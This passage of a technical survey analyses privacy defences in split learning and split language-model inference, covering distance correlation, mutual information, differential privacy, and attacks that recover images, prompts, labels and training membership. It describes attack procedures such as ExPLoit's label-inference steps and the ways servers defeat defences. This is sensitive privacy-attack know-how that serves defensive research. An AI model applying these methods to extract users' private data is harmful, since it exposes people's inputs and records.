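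Low mutual information does not imply a finite ε either. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that mutual information depends on how common each input is. A sufficiently rare input adds almost nothing to the average, even if its messages reveal it.

One remedy is to take the highest mutual information over all possible data distributions, so that no input counts as rare, but even this does not guarantee a finite ε. Suppose a client sends a secret bit in one message out of 1,000 and a blank in the rest. The mutual information is at most 0.001 bits for every distribution, but a message that contains the bit reveals it with certainty.

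Cuff and Yu prove a partial converse. If the mutual information is at most I nats for every distribution, the client satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ = √(2I). A bound of 0.001 bits gives δ = 0.037, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. NoPeek and the other dependence-reduction defences do not meet even this condition, because they measure dependence only on their training data.

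### Two worked examples

Suppose a client holds a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under randomised response at ε = 1, the client sends the true bit with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and the opposite bit with probability 0.269. Edelmann and colleagues note that, for two fair bits, distance correlation equals the absolute value of ordinary correlation. The distance correlation between the secret bit and the sent bit is therefore 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, or tanh(0.5), and their mutual information is 0.16 bits.

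The lowest distance correlation that Vepakomma and colleagues report for NoPeek in their 2020 paper is 0.22. Randomised response would need an ε of about 0.45 to score that low, whereas the NoPeek encoder has no finite ε. The two scores are not directly comparable, because NoPeek's is an estimate for whole images and the one for randomised response is an exact value for one bit. But the example shows that a mechanism with a formal guarantee can have a higher distance correlation than one without.

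In the second example, one person in 1,000 belongs to some group, such as patients with a rare disease. Each person again has a secret bit, now written as −1 or +1. The encoder sends the bit if the person belongs to the group and sends 0 otherwise.

Let g = 0.001 be the share of people in the group. The squared distance covariance between bit and output is g², or 0.000001, because only pairs of people who both belong to the group contribute to it. The squared distance variance is 1 for the bit and about 2g², or 0.000002, for the output. The distance correlation is therefore

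√(0.000001 / √(1 × 0.000002)) ≈ 0.027

The mutual information between bit and output is 0.001 bits, since one person in 1,000 reveals one full bit.

| | Randomised response | Rare-group encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | No finite value |
| Distance correlation | 0.46 | 0.027 |
| Mutual information | 0.16 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Highest certainty about a person's bit | 73% | 100% |

The rare-group encoder looks 17 times safer than randomised response by distance correlation and 160 times safer by mutual information, but it completely exposes about 1,000 out of a million users.

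Testing an attack on random users would not reliably reveal the problem. An attacker who guesses everyone's bit is right 50.05 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A test on 1,000 random people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the group.

The highest mutual information over all distributions would reveal the leak. If group members were common enough, the output could convey up to 1.58 bits about a person's bit and group membership together.

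### Estimating distance correlation

So far the scores have been exact values, but a client has to estimate them from a batch of examples. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, show how misleading the usual estimate can be. They generated 30 pairs of independent random vectors at each of several sizes. The true distance correlation was 0 every time:

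| Coordinates per vector | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.9995 | −0.09 |

This happens because the two tables of distances share a pattern that the estimate counts as dependence. In high dimensions, independent random points are all about equally far apart, but each point is at distance 0 from itself, so both tables have zeros on the diagonal and nearly equal values everywhere else.

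The corrected version adjusts the diagonal and the other entries separately, so that its average for independent data is 0. It estimates the square of the distance correlation and can be slightly negative. With 30 independent examples in high dimensions, it varies by about 0.05 from batch to batch. The square of NoPeek's 0.22 is also about 0.05, so one batch of 30 could not reliably distinguish such a score from independence.

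Vepakomma and colleagues' published code uses the uncorrected estimate. Its bias makes scores too high, so the bias alone does not make an encoder look safer than it is. But training is designed to lower the estimate, and may do so partly by lowering the bias. If the representations come to vary in fewer directions, the distances between them become less equal, and the score can fall even if the true dependence does not.

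Even the exact value can be misleading when the input and the representation have very different sizes. Edelmann and colleagues cite a proof that the distance correlation between two normally distributed vectors approaches 0 as one gains entries and the other stays the same size, however strongly they depend on each other. If an input consists of 3,072 independent normal values and the client sends one of them unchanged, the distance correlation between input and message is only about 0.13. If the client sends seven unchanged, it is still only about 0.22. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so these figures do not apply directly to photographs.

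High dimensions also weaken the main advantage of distance correlation, its ability to detect non-linear dependence. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) show that the sample distance covariance between long vectors is roughly a sum of squared ordinary covariances between their coordinates, so a test based on it can detect only linear dependence. For example, an encoder could square each of thousands of independent values distributed symmetrically around 0. The true distance correlation between its input and output would be close to 0, yet the server could recover the size of every value, though not its sign. The effect is probably weaker for photographs, because correlated pixels behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

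Papers also calculate the score in different ways. In their tests on electrocardiograms, Abuadbba and colleagues shortened each heartbeat to the length of a channel, compared the two sequences, and averaged the scores over 10,000 heartbeats. Their 0.89 therefore measures whether a channel has the same shape as the signal, whereas NoPeek's 0.22 measures whether images that are far apart have representations that are far apart. An average over channels could also have been misleading. With eight convolutional layers on the client instead of two, some channels resembled the signal much less, but the most revealing one still scored 0.69.

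### Certifying that mutual information is low

Some defences estimate mutual information with a helper network, as in Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE). The network assigns a number T(x, z) to each pair of input and representation, and the estimate is

average of T over true pairs − ln (average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

Training adjusts the network to maximise this value. Like the helper-network estimate described earlier, it is a lower bound, but a client needs an upper bound to show that an encoder is safe.

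Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, illustrate the problem using a client that sends one of 256 equally likely symbols unchanged. The true leakage is 8 bits, but the estimate is 0 if the helper network assigns 0 to every pair. A second lower-bound estimator would not help, because combining two lower bounds does not give an upper bound.

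A better network cannot fully solve the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that a reliable lower bound from N samples cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of N, unless it relies on assumptions about the distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives this limit as ln N. For 60,000 images, the limit is 11 nats, or about 16 bits, even if the encoder sends every image unchanged. Establishing a leak of 100 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰ samples.

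An upper limit that holds without assumptions is also hard to obtain, because the sample may miss the inputs that leak most. If an encoder leaves one image in 10,000 unchanged, those images alone could contribute up to 2.5 bits to the average leakage. A test on 10,000 images has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

There is an exception when the input and the message can each take only a limited number of values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals for this case that need no assumptions about the distribution or the sample size. A client could use them to check whether a message with a few possible values leaks a yes-or-no attribute. They are unlikely to help with a representation of 4,096 numbers, which has far more possible values than anyone could sample.

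### A reanalysis of split language-model defences

Politis and Pappas's 256-symbol example comes from a reanalysis, published in November 2026, of their own research programme on split language models. They took four sets of experiments and two broader security claims, and checked whether the records supported each conclusion. They recalculated results from the saved files but trained no new models or attacks. Each claim received one of five labels:

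- **Breach:** a properly calibrated attack found a leak.
- **Non-detection:** a calibrated attack stayed within the limit set for it.
- **Undetermined:** the necessary attacks were missing or failed their calibration.
- **Invalid:** an error meant that the score measured something else.
- **Out of scope:** the claim went beyond the attacker or setting in the test.

In one set of experiments, the client mixed decoy rows with the representations of real text. Attacks on the representations alone stayed within the limit of one percentage point above guessing. But the client also returned gradients to the server, and those for the decoys were exactly zero, so the server could separate real rows from decoys in all 4,096 messages inspected in each run. Attacks that used both the gradients and the representations exceeded the limit. The low dependence score was correct for the representations but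 did not cover the gradients.

An indexing error made another defence seem to resist reconstruction. The evaluation paired each token's representation with the next token in the text, so it measured how well an attacker could predict the next token instead of how well they could recover the current one.

The largest set covered 19 configurations and 232 training runs. It used probes, which are small models trained to recover one kind of information. A probe qualified only if it found a known leak in an unprotected model and found nothing when the correct answers were shuffled. Only four of the 24 required probes qualified, so the other 20 could not show that a defence worked. The four that qualified still found leaks in 13 configurations. The other six configurations failed because the model lost too much quality or gained too little from the server's layers.

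Politis and Pappas then examined a pilot with rebuilt probes and seven defences that used noise or rounded the representations. One probe estimated how much of a text was punctuation. Where it qualified, the correlation between its estimates and the true values exceeded the baseline by 0.79 to 0.89; the limit was 0.02. A second probe predicted which of five classes the next byte belonged to. Its accuracy exceeded the baseline by about 10 to 11 percentage points for all seven defences; the limit was two points.

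In another recorded case, the client multiplied its representations by a secret rotation that changed from session to session. An eavesdropper without the key recovered 3.71 per cent of tokens overall, but between 2.34 and 5.73 per cent in individual sessions. A rotation preserves all distances, so the rotated representations have a distance correlation of 1 with the originals, even though this attack mostly failed. The rotation does not protect the representations from the server, which holds the key.

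The reanalysis cannot show how common such errors are elsewhere. Politis and Pappas chose the cases after they knew the results, the experiments shared code and data, and each configuration in the two largest sets had only three or four training seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The negative findings are stronger, because a calibrated attack that succeeds proves a leak even if other attacks fail.

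### When an average is enough

Average measures are useful when the client knows what inputs to expect and is mainly concerned about reconstruction of a typical one. Suppose an attacker has to pick the right photograph from 60,000 equally likely ones. By Fano's inequality, the chance of success is at most (I + 1) / log₂ 60,000, where I is the mutual information in bits. If I is 1 bit, the attacker succeeds less than 13 per cent of the time on average, whatever method it uses. The client still has to establish that I is low, which is easier with a random layer such as MID's, because the client can calculate the layer's penalty for each input and average it over a sample to estimate an upper limit on I.

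An infinite ε does not always mean serious harm, either. In an extreme version of an example by Alvim and colleagues, the input is one of 1,000 equally likely values, and the client sends one of the other 999 at random. Each message rules out one value with certainty, so no finite ε applies. Yet the attacker's chance of guessing the input rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. The mutual information, 0.0014 bits, describes this leak better than ε does.

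Worst-case protection also limits the information the server can use for its task. Cuff and Yu note that if every two inputs must be hard to tell apart, as in local differential privacy, the message contains at most ε nats of information of any kind.

The client may also add extra noise to cover inputs that never occur. A factory camera might photograph only parts on a conveyor belt, yet the noise must be large enough to hide the difference between an image of a part and an image of a beach. Suppose the representations of all real parts lie within 0.1C of a central point, where C is the clipping length. Any two of them are then at most 0.2C apart, but the standard method adds noise for a distance of 2C, ten times as much as these inputs need.

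A client that knows this can keep the formal guarantee with a tenth of the noise if it chooses the central point without using private data and clips every representation to within 0.1C of that point. A photograph of a beach would have the same protection as any other, though clipping would distort its representation and the server would probably misclassify it. The accuracy ceiling for local differential privacy would still apply, because the parts must remain hard to tell apart.

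## Which attacks each defence stops

A defence can stop one attack and do nothing against another. Its effect depends on what the attacker wants and on whether the attacker only reads messages or also sends false ones. Many published tests cover only one of the messages an attacker can see.

### Recovering inputs: a malicious server

If the client trains with NoPeek during a feature-space hijacking attack, the distance-correlation term works against the server's false gradients, and the result depends on which is stronger.

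Pasquini and colleagues tested NoPeek against this attack on MNIST digits, varying α₁, the weight on distance correlation in NoPeek's loss. At α₁ = 100 the defence did not affect the attack. It worked only at far higher values, up to 10,000, where the distance-correlation term dominated the loss. The encoder then could not learn the server's false task, and would also have failed to learn an honest one.

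Even those weights protect the client only if the server cooperates, because the server decides how large a gradient to return. When Pasquini and colleagues multiplied the server's loss by 25, the attack succeeded at every α₁ they tried. Multiplying by 25 shifts the balance as much as cutting α₁ from 10,000 to 400, and a server could choose a larger factor. The client could clip the gradients it receives, but that would also weaken the training signal from an honest server.

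A representation can have a low distance correlation with its input and still be easy to decode. Pasquini and colleagues trained an encoder on celebrity faces to have both properties. Its distance correlation fell as low as that of an encoder trained only to lower the score, yet a decoder could still recover the faces. As with the two sine waves, the representation depended on the input in a way that distance correlation barely detects. A malicious server can steer the client towards such an encoder, and the NoPeek term then no longer hinders the attack.

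Researchers disagree about whether a client would notice hijacking. Cihangiroglu and colleagues consider it detectable, so they focus on passive attacks. Pasquini and colleagues are more doubtful, even for a U-shaped split, where the client calculates the loss itself. The server can train a second network on the real task and send that network's outputs to the client. The loss then falls as expected, so a client that monitors only its loss would not notice that its encoder is receiving nothing but false gradients.

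In Gawron and Stubbings' tests, using a differentially private optimiser on the client did not stop hijacking at ε = 10. Clipping each representation and adding noise to it limits what even a hijacked encoder reveals, as long as the client counts the privacy loss over all its messages.

### Recovering inputs: a server that follows the protocol

Pasquini and colleagues conceded that NoPeek seemed to offer reasonable security against a passive server. Later tests support this only in part.

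*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) attacks small networks whose first three layers run on the client. The server has the encoder's design but not its weights or any images similar to the client's. It fits a guessed image and a copy of the encoder to the client's message. On MNIST, the attack's error rose from 0.065 without a defence to 0.078 with distance-correlation training (α₁ = 1). On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 0.177 to 0.181.

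Erdoğan and colleagues judged the recovered images to be of high quality, but only the pictures support this, because the errors are large. For comparison, a plain grey image would have an error of about 0.095 on MNIST if pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack also seems limited to small networks, because Zhu and colleagues could not recognise anything in its reconstructions from a 20-layer ResNet at any of the four cuts they tried.

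Erdoğan and colleagues also tested NoPeek against two attacks by He and colleagues. NoPeek seriously hindered the attack by a server that had neither the encoder's weights nor the ability to query it, but a server with the weights still obtained good images. NoPeek is therefore a poor choice where the encoder is public.

SDAR, the passive attack by Zhu and colleagues, is a harder test. With seven of the ResNet's nine blocks on the client, the attack's error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0258 when the server did not know the encoder's design. The same network without its shortcut connections was somewhat more resistant, with an error of 0.035.

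Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR against distance-correlation training on CIFAR-100. They weighted the task by 1 − α and the distance correlation by α, and trained the stand-in with the same extra term so that it would imitate a defended encoder:

| α | Attack's error (MSE) | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.3% |
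| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.6% |

They conclude that the defence is not viable, because images were still recognisable at α = 0.8 and accuracy had dropped sharply. The table shows a better trade-off at α = 0.4, where the attack's error almost doubled and accuracy fell by two percentage points. Raising α to 0.8 lowered accuracy by another 20 points and added almost no protection. An attacker who always guessed the average colour would have an error of about 0.07, so the attack was still clearly recovering some information about the images at α = 0.4. The accuracies are for training images, and the drop in accuracy on new images could be different.

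Two common remedies for overfitting did not help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the error only to 0.025 at a rate of 0.8, where training accuracy was 40 per cent. Penalties on large weights made no clear difference.

Zhu and colleagues did not test differential privacy. They argue that it would make the representations of all inputs nearly the same and leave the network useless. That is a fair argument at small ε, but it is not known how well SDAR would work against weaker noise, like the noise that stopped reconstruction in Ryu and colleagues' tests.

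*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to reconstruct faces. The paper tests the attack at the first of three split points against three defences, NoPeek, Siamese and DISCO. Siamese and DISCO offered little protection. NoPeek considerably reduced the quality of the reconstructions, but an older attack, GLASS, still reached an SSIM of 0.70 against it, and the new attack did better than GLASS.

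### Recovering prompts from split language models

Text is easier to recover exactly than an image because each token comes from a known vocabulary. An attacker with only an approximate reconstruction of a token can still recover it exactly if the correct token is the nearest match in the vocabulary.

The attack in *What Does the Server See?* assumes a passive server that has the whole model, including the client's layers. With the first five blocks on the client, the attack recovered more than 98 per cent of prompt tokens for most of the Qwen3 and Falcon3 models tested, which had 0.6 to 30 billion weights. One of the two test sets was patients' questions to doctors. The attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card for a model with eight billion weights.

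The defences in the main test were Gaussian noise and setting the smallest activations to zero. The table gives the percentage of tokens in the reconstructed prompts that were correct, for general questions:

| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 95.7 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Noise level 1 | 3.6 | 78.7 |
| 70% of activations set to zero | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| 90% of activations set to zero | 27.8 | 34.4 |

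At noise level 1, Qwen3 also stopped giving sensible answers. Asked why some people enjoy being scared, it wrote about whether an investment would be profitable. The same noise did much less to hide prompts sent to Falcon3, probably because that model's activations are larger.

Keeping more of the model on the client helped somewhat. With half the activations set to zero, the attack recovered 99.8 per cent of tokens correctly when the client kept two blocks and 77.7 per cent when it kept seven.

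The paper proposes a more targeted defence, PriPert, which searches for a change to the activations that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. In the example about being scared, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish and the model still answered the question. But the server generates the answer, which mentioned people who like horror movies and roller coasters, so anyone who read it could work out what the client had asked.

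Clients can keep the model's last layers so that the server does not see the answer in plain text. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) warns that the server can still approximate the answer by passing its own output through the last layers of a public model. Most existing defences alter what the client sends at the start and give limited protection against this attack.

### Inferring an attribute

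An encoder can hide most of an input and still reveal a particular fact about it. A yes-or-no attribute is a single bit, so an encoder could preserve it, discard almost everything else in a photograph and still have a low distance correlation. In the earlier example, a client that sent one of 3,072 independent values unchanged scored only 0.13. If that value were the patient's sex, the client would reveal it despite the low score.

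The task may also reveal the attribute. If 90 per cent of the people in a class share an attribute, a server that learns a person is in that class can guess the attribute with 90 per cent accuracy. No encoder can prevent this while still conveying the class.

Pasquini and colleagues state that distance-correlation training does not prevent attribute inference, but they report no measurement of this. They did test the attack on a client with no defence, using 400 photographs of 40 people. A hijacking server inferred who was in each photograph from the client's messages, using a single-layer classifier trained on labelled photographs of the same people. The classifier reached perfect accuracy within the first few iterations.

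Local differential privacy protects every attribute at once. The accuracy ceiling for two classes applies to any yes-or-no attribute whose two values are equally common, so the client does not have to know which attribute the attacker wants to infer. Du and colleagues' noise also made attribute inference less successful in tests.

### Inferring labels from gradients

In vertical federated learning, the company with the inputs can infer labels from the gradients it receives. The attack based on gradient length described earlier needs two classes, one of them rare. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2023), in *ExPLoit*, removed both conditions:

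1. The attacker follows the protocol and records each representation it sends and each gradient it receives.
2. It sets up a stand-in for the label owner's network and a guessed label for every example.
3. It calculates the gradients that these would produce, and adjusts both the network and the guesses until the gradients match the recorded ones.

Two further terms in the loss push each guess towards a single class and the overall mix of classes towards its known proportions. They help the attack greatly when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, the attack found 94.4 per cent of the labels with these terms and 20.4 per cent without.

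On CIFAR-10, the attack found 99.5 per cent of the labels after ten epochs of training. It groups examples by class, so when classes are equally common the attacker also needs one known example of each to name the groups. The attack is less accurate when the label owner holds more of the network. Adding three blocks to the label owner's part reduced the share of CIFAR-100 labels it found from 94.4 to 65.7 per cent.

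Kariyappa and Qureshi defended against the attack by having the label owner clip each gradient to length 1 and add Gaussian noise. On Fashion-MNIST this lowered the attack's accuracy by 51.8 per cent and the classifier's by only 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, lowering the attack's accuracy by 79 per cent also lowered test accuracy by 38 per cent. They suggest that the noisy gradients train the encoder badly, and that this matters more for complex images.

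A U-shaped split does not reliably hide the labels either, because the client sends gradients to the server. If the client keeps only the last layer and trains on one example at a time, the server can calculate the gradient for every possible label and pick the label whose gradient is closest to the one it received. Erdoğan and colleagues recovered every label this way. SDAR found about 98 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels in a U-shaped split by training a stand-in for the client's last layers as well.

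### Label differential privacy

Kariyappa and Qureshi also describe label differential privacy, a defence with a formal guarantee. The label owner applies randomised response once to each label. For ten classes and ε = 3, 69 per cent of the labels stay correct. The label owner then gives the noisy labels to the input owner, who trains the whole network. Because the noise is already in the labels, training for more epochs does not weaken the guarantee.

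Kariyappa and Qureshi object that the label owner then has no control over the finished model. The two companies could avoid this by using the noisy labels in ordinary split learning. Every gradient would then depend on the labels only through their noisy versions, so by post-processing the guarantee would cover the gradients too.

The differential privacy guarantee limits how much one person's label can affect the result. It does not stop the network from learning to predict labels, which is the purpose of training. An input owner with an accurate model can run the model on its own records and guess most labels correctly, including those that randomised response changed.

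### Inferring labels from a trained encoder

An encoder that has learned the task tends to place inputs of the same class close together, so an attacker who holds it can recover labels without gradients. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies two such attacks on a trained encoder. An attacker with a few labelled examples per class can train a replacement for the missing layers, while one with only unlabelled inputs can cluster their representations.

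Their defence takes its idea from electric charges, which repel each other and collect on the surface of a conductor. It scales all representations to the same length, so that they lie on a sphere, and adds a penalty to the loss for every pair z and z′ from the same class:

1 / (angle between z and z′)

The penalty is large for pairs that are close together, so training spreads each class out towards its boundary with the others. A network trained on the full dataset can still learn that boundary, but an attacker with only a few examples is likely to misplace it. Clustering also fails, because members of a class are no longer close together.

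Zheng and colleagues compared the potential-energy loss with two other defences on three image datasets and one text dataset. One of these defences used distance correlation, as NoPeek does, but measured it between the representation and the label rather than between the representation and the input. At the same test accuracy, the attacker's accuracy was clearly lower with the potential-energy loss. When the attacker used clustering, this loss always made the representations less useful to them than the raw inputs. Distance correlation did worse because it mainly moves different classes closer together, and many pairs of examples from the same class stayed very close to each other.

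The other defence was a simple form of label differential privacy that changed between 1 and 16 per cent of the training labels. With ten classes, this corresponds to an ε from about 7 down to about 4. The defence did badly against clustering because the network still learned what examples of each class had in common.

Zheng and colleagues note that their method protects only the use of the finished model, not its training, and gives no theoretical limit on leakage. It also conflicts with some defences for inputs. It spreads out representations of the same class, which may preserve details of the inputs, while LightSplit's compaction pulls them together, which should make clustering easier. A system that has to hide both inputs and labels therefore cannot simply add the two penalties together.

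### Gradients that reveal the decoys

Gradients can undo a defence even when they reveal no labels. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes the decoy system included in their later reanalysis. Each message had 32 real rows and 48 decoys, and the server could identify the decoys because their gradients were zero.

The separation exposed little of the text. An attack on the content correctly identified only 0.65 to 1.5 more tokens per hundred than always guessing the most common token would. Most of that information was already in the representations, and the gradients mainly helped locate it.

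Politis and Pappas then clipped each row's gradient and added noise. This removed the exact zeros and reduced every attack they scored to about the level of guessing, while raising the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats. The noise harmed performance far less than the noise Kariyappa and Qureshi needed, probably because it did not have to hide each label's effect on a classifier.

Real rows may still be partly distinguishable from decoys, though. With 64 coordinates per row and noise of 0.35 times the clipping length on each, a real row whose gradient reaches that length would still be longer than a decoy about 68 per cent of the time. The check for separation tested only for exact zeros, so it would have missed this difference.

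### Membership in the training set

DP-SGD limits membership inference directly. Let S be the set of trained networks for which an attacker would say "this record was in the training data". The probability of S with the record is the attack's rate of correct accusations, and the probability without it is the rate of false ones. The definition of differential privacy then gives

correct accusations ≤ e^ε · false accusations + δ

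If δ is treated as zero, an attacker who wrongly labels 1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of members at ε = 1 and 7.4 per cent at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the limit is over 99.9 per cent.

Dependence reduction penalises the dependence of representations on inputs, but it does not limit how much one example can change the weights. The network can still memorise training examples, which many membership attacks exploit. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, training accuracy was still 94 per cent at α = 0.4. Networks of this kind usually classify no more than about 70 per cent of new CIFAR-100 images correctly, so this one probably still treated its training images very differently from others.

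DP-SGD limits what someone who sees only the trained network can learn about any one training record. In split learning, a server that has the encoder's weights can encode a record it already holds and check whether the result matches any of the client's messages. Neither DP-SGD nor NoPeek prevents an exact match, because neither adds noise to the messages.

### What the whole population reveals

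Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population that the model is meant to learn. Suppose a network learns from thousands of patients that a pattern in a heart trace indicates a disease. An insurer with the network and a customer's trace can then infer whether the customer has the disease, even if that customer was never in the training data. Differential privacy guarantees only that the insurer would have reached almost the same conclusion if the customer's record had been left out of the training data.

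Whether an attack reveals a group or an individual depends on how the training data are grouped into classes. Pasquini and colleagues describe a malicious client that trains an image generator, using the shared network to judge how well its images fit a class that only other clients have. With handwritten digits, the attack produces a typical 7, which reveals little about anyone. They also ran it on the collection of 40 people, where each person is a class, so a typical image of a class resembles a particular person. They tested no defence against the attack. DP-SGD with a guarantee per photograph would protect each person much less than each photograph, because each person has ten photographs.

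### Coverage by attack

In the table, "covered by proof" applies only if the clipping and noise are correct and the total ε is small. "In part" means the defence made the attack less accurate but did not stop it.

| Attack | Covered by proof | Resisted in tests | Broken | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering inputs, malicious server | Local differential privacy | – | NoPeek; DP-SGD on the client at ε = 10 | LightSplit |
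| Recovering inputs, passive server during training | Local differential privacy | NoPeek and LightSplit, in part | Dropout; penalties on large weights | DP-SGD on the client |
| Recovering photographs in split inference | Local differential privacy | NoPeek, in part | Siamese; DISCO | LightSplit |
| Recovering prompts from language models | Local differential privacy for the whole text | PriPert | Weak noise; setting activations to zero; DP-SGD | NoPeek |
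| Inferring an attribute | Local differential privacy | Du and colleagues' noise | Noise or rounding without a guarantee, in language models | NoPeek |
| Inferring labels from gradients | Label differential privacy, for what one label adds | Gradient noise, at a high cost on harder tasks | U-shaped split | Potential-energy loss |
| Inferring labels from a trained encoder | – | Potential-energy loss; distance correlation with labels, in part | Changing a few labels at random, against clustering | LightSplit |
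| Membership, from the finished network | DP-SGD | – | – | NoPeek; LightSplit |

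## Provable limits on reconstruction for trained encoders

A client that mainly wants to prevent reconstruction can avoid the accuracy ceiling of local differential privacy by accepting a weaker guarantee, which the theorems of Carlini and colleagues do not rule out. Researchers have since proved such guarantees for encoders that a client has already trained. Most methods measure how strongly the representation responds to small changes in the input, and the client uses this measurement to set the noise.

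### Metric differential privacy and the Lipschitz constant

Metric differential privacy, which Split-and-Denoise applies to single tokens, works with any chosen distance d(x, x′) between inputs. For every set S of messages,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Two photographs of the same face in slightly different light remain hard to tell apart, while a photograph of a cat may be easy to distinguish from one of a lorry.

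The client needs the encoder's Lipschitz constant L to set the noise. L is the largest ratio of a change in the encoder's output to the change in input that caused it. If L is 5, two inputs 0.1 apart have representations at most 0.5 apart. Adding Laplace noise with scale L/ε to every coordinate then satisfies the definition, provided the client measures the distance between representations as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Split-and-Denoise avoided this calculation because its client adds noise directly to the token vectors.

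Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information* that finding the Lipschitz constant L of a deep network exactly is NP-hard. Earlier image systems with metric differential privacy therefore used very simple encoders, such as blurring or a single convolutional layer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper bound on L, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each already give a bound of 1,024, and the noise has to grow with the bound.

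*Power Mechanism* (2025) instead adds a privacy term to the training loss so that the trained encoder satisfies a guarantee of this type. Its proof relies on an estimate of the input data's distribution. A closely related guarantee in *Inference Privacy* (2024) keeps the post-processing and composition properties of differential privacy.

The guarantee is only as meaningful as the distance it is based on. In *𝑑X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) examined a common method that adds noise to each word's vector and replaces the word with one near the result. The method nearly always returned either the original word or a completely unrelated one, instead of the expected word of similar meaning.

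### Propose, test, release

In *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023) avoid the global Lipschitz constant by measuring the encoder's response only near the client's own input. Their guarantee applies the standard (ε, δ)-differential privacy inequality only to pairs of inputs within a distance R of each other.

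A separate network first compresses each image to a code of eight or ten numbers, and the encoder works on this code. Singh and colleagues also measure distances between codes, because two images with similar content can differ in a great many pixels. The client then follows these steps:

1. It proposes a limit Δ on the local Lipschitz constant. Singh and colleagues use the average over the training data plus three standard deviations.
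2. It searches for the largest neighbourhood of the private input in which the limit holds. A solver calculates the exact Lipschitz constant for each neighbourhood tried. Half the radius of the largest one is the safety margin, which is 0 if the limit fails even within R.
3. It adds Laplace noise with scale R/ε to the margin. If the result is not above ln(1/δ) · R/ε, it sends only a refusal.
4. Otherwise it sends the representation with Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε.

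The test needs its own noise because a refusal would otherwise reveal that the input lies in a region where the encoder is unusually sensitive. Moving the input changes the margin by no more than the distance moved, so the noise in step 3 can hide the difference between two inputs within distance R of each other.

If Δ is too low for an input, the test lets that input through with probability δ/2. Singh and colleagues prove that the whole procedure has a (2ε, δ/2) guarantee within distance R.

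In their experiments δ was 0.05, so an input that should have failed had a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. This is much weaker than the δ of 10⁻⁵ common elsewhere. They set R to 0.5 for MNIST digits, 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for UTKFace, after looking at how far apart similar images were. The table compares their method with ordinary local differential privacy applied to the codes (accuracies in per cent):

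| Images | Local, ε = 1 | Within R, ε = 1 | Local, ε = 5 | Within R, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten classes) | 10.8 | 51.4 | 19.3 | 89.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (ten classes) | 10.1 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 67.8 |
| UTKFace (two classes) | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 71.8 |

For ten classes, full local differential privacy allows at most 23 per cent accuracy at ε = 1. Even if the total is ε = 2, as the proof suggests, the limit is 48 per cent with δ included. The 51.4 per cent accuracy for MNIST is possible because two different digits can be further apart than R, and the server may then distinguish them easily. The same ε therefore gives much less protection here than under full local differential privacy, and the columns differ mostly because the two guarantees differ.

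Reconstruction tests also show that the protection can be limited. Singh and colleagues trained a decoder on the noisy representations. At ε = 5, the SSIM for MNIST was 0.58 with R = 0.4 and 0.50 with R = 0.6, well above the 0.3 that He and colleagues treated as unrecognisable. At ε = 1, the scores were 0.29 and 0.23. For faces with R = 0.1, the SSIM was 0.48 at ε = 1 and 0.52 at ε = 10. The amount of noise made little difference there, probably because compressing each face to ten numbers had already removed most of the detail.

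The short codes also keep the calculation feasible, because the time to find the exact Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the size of the encoder's input. The calculation took about 2 seconds per MNIST image and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. The solver works only for networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Unusual inputs may also fail the test and get no answer. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the classifier would probably have misclassified them, but in a hospital these inputs could come from the patients who most need a result.

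### How training lowers the noise

The noise is proportional to Δ, so an encoder that responds less to small changes needs less noise. Singh and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz constant fell as they gave more weight to adversarial training. Adversarial training offers no formal guarantee itself, but it can thus reduce the noise needed to obtain one.

A smaller constant is not enough, however. Dividing every representation by ten would cut both the constant and the noise to a tenth, but the classes would also be ten times closer together and no easier to tell apart. Training has to reduce the response to small changes while keeping the classes separate.

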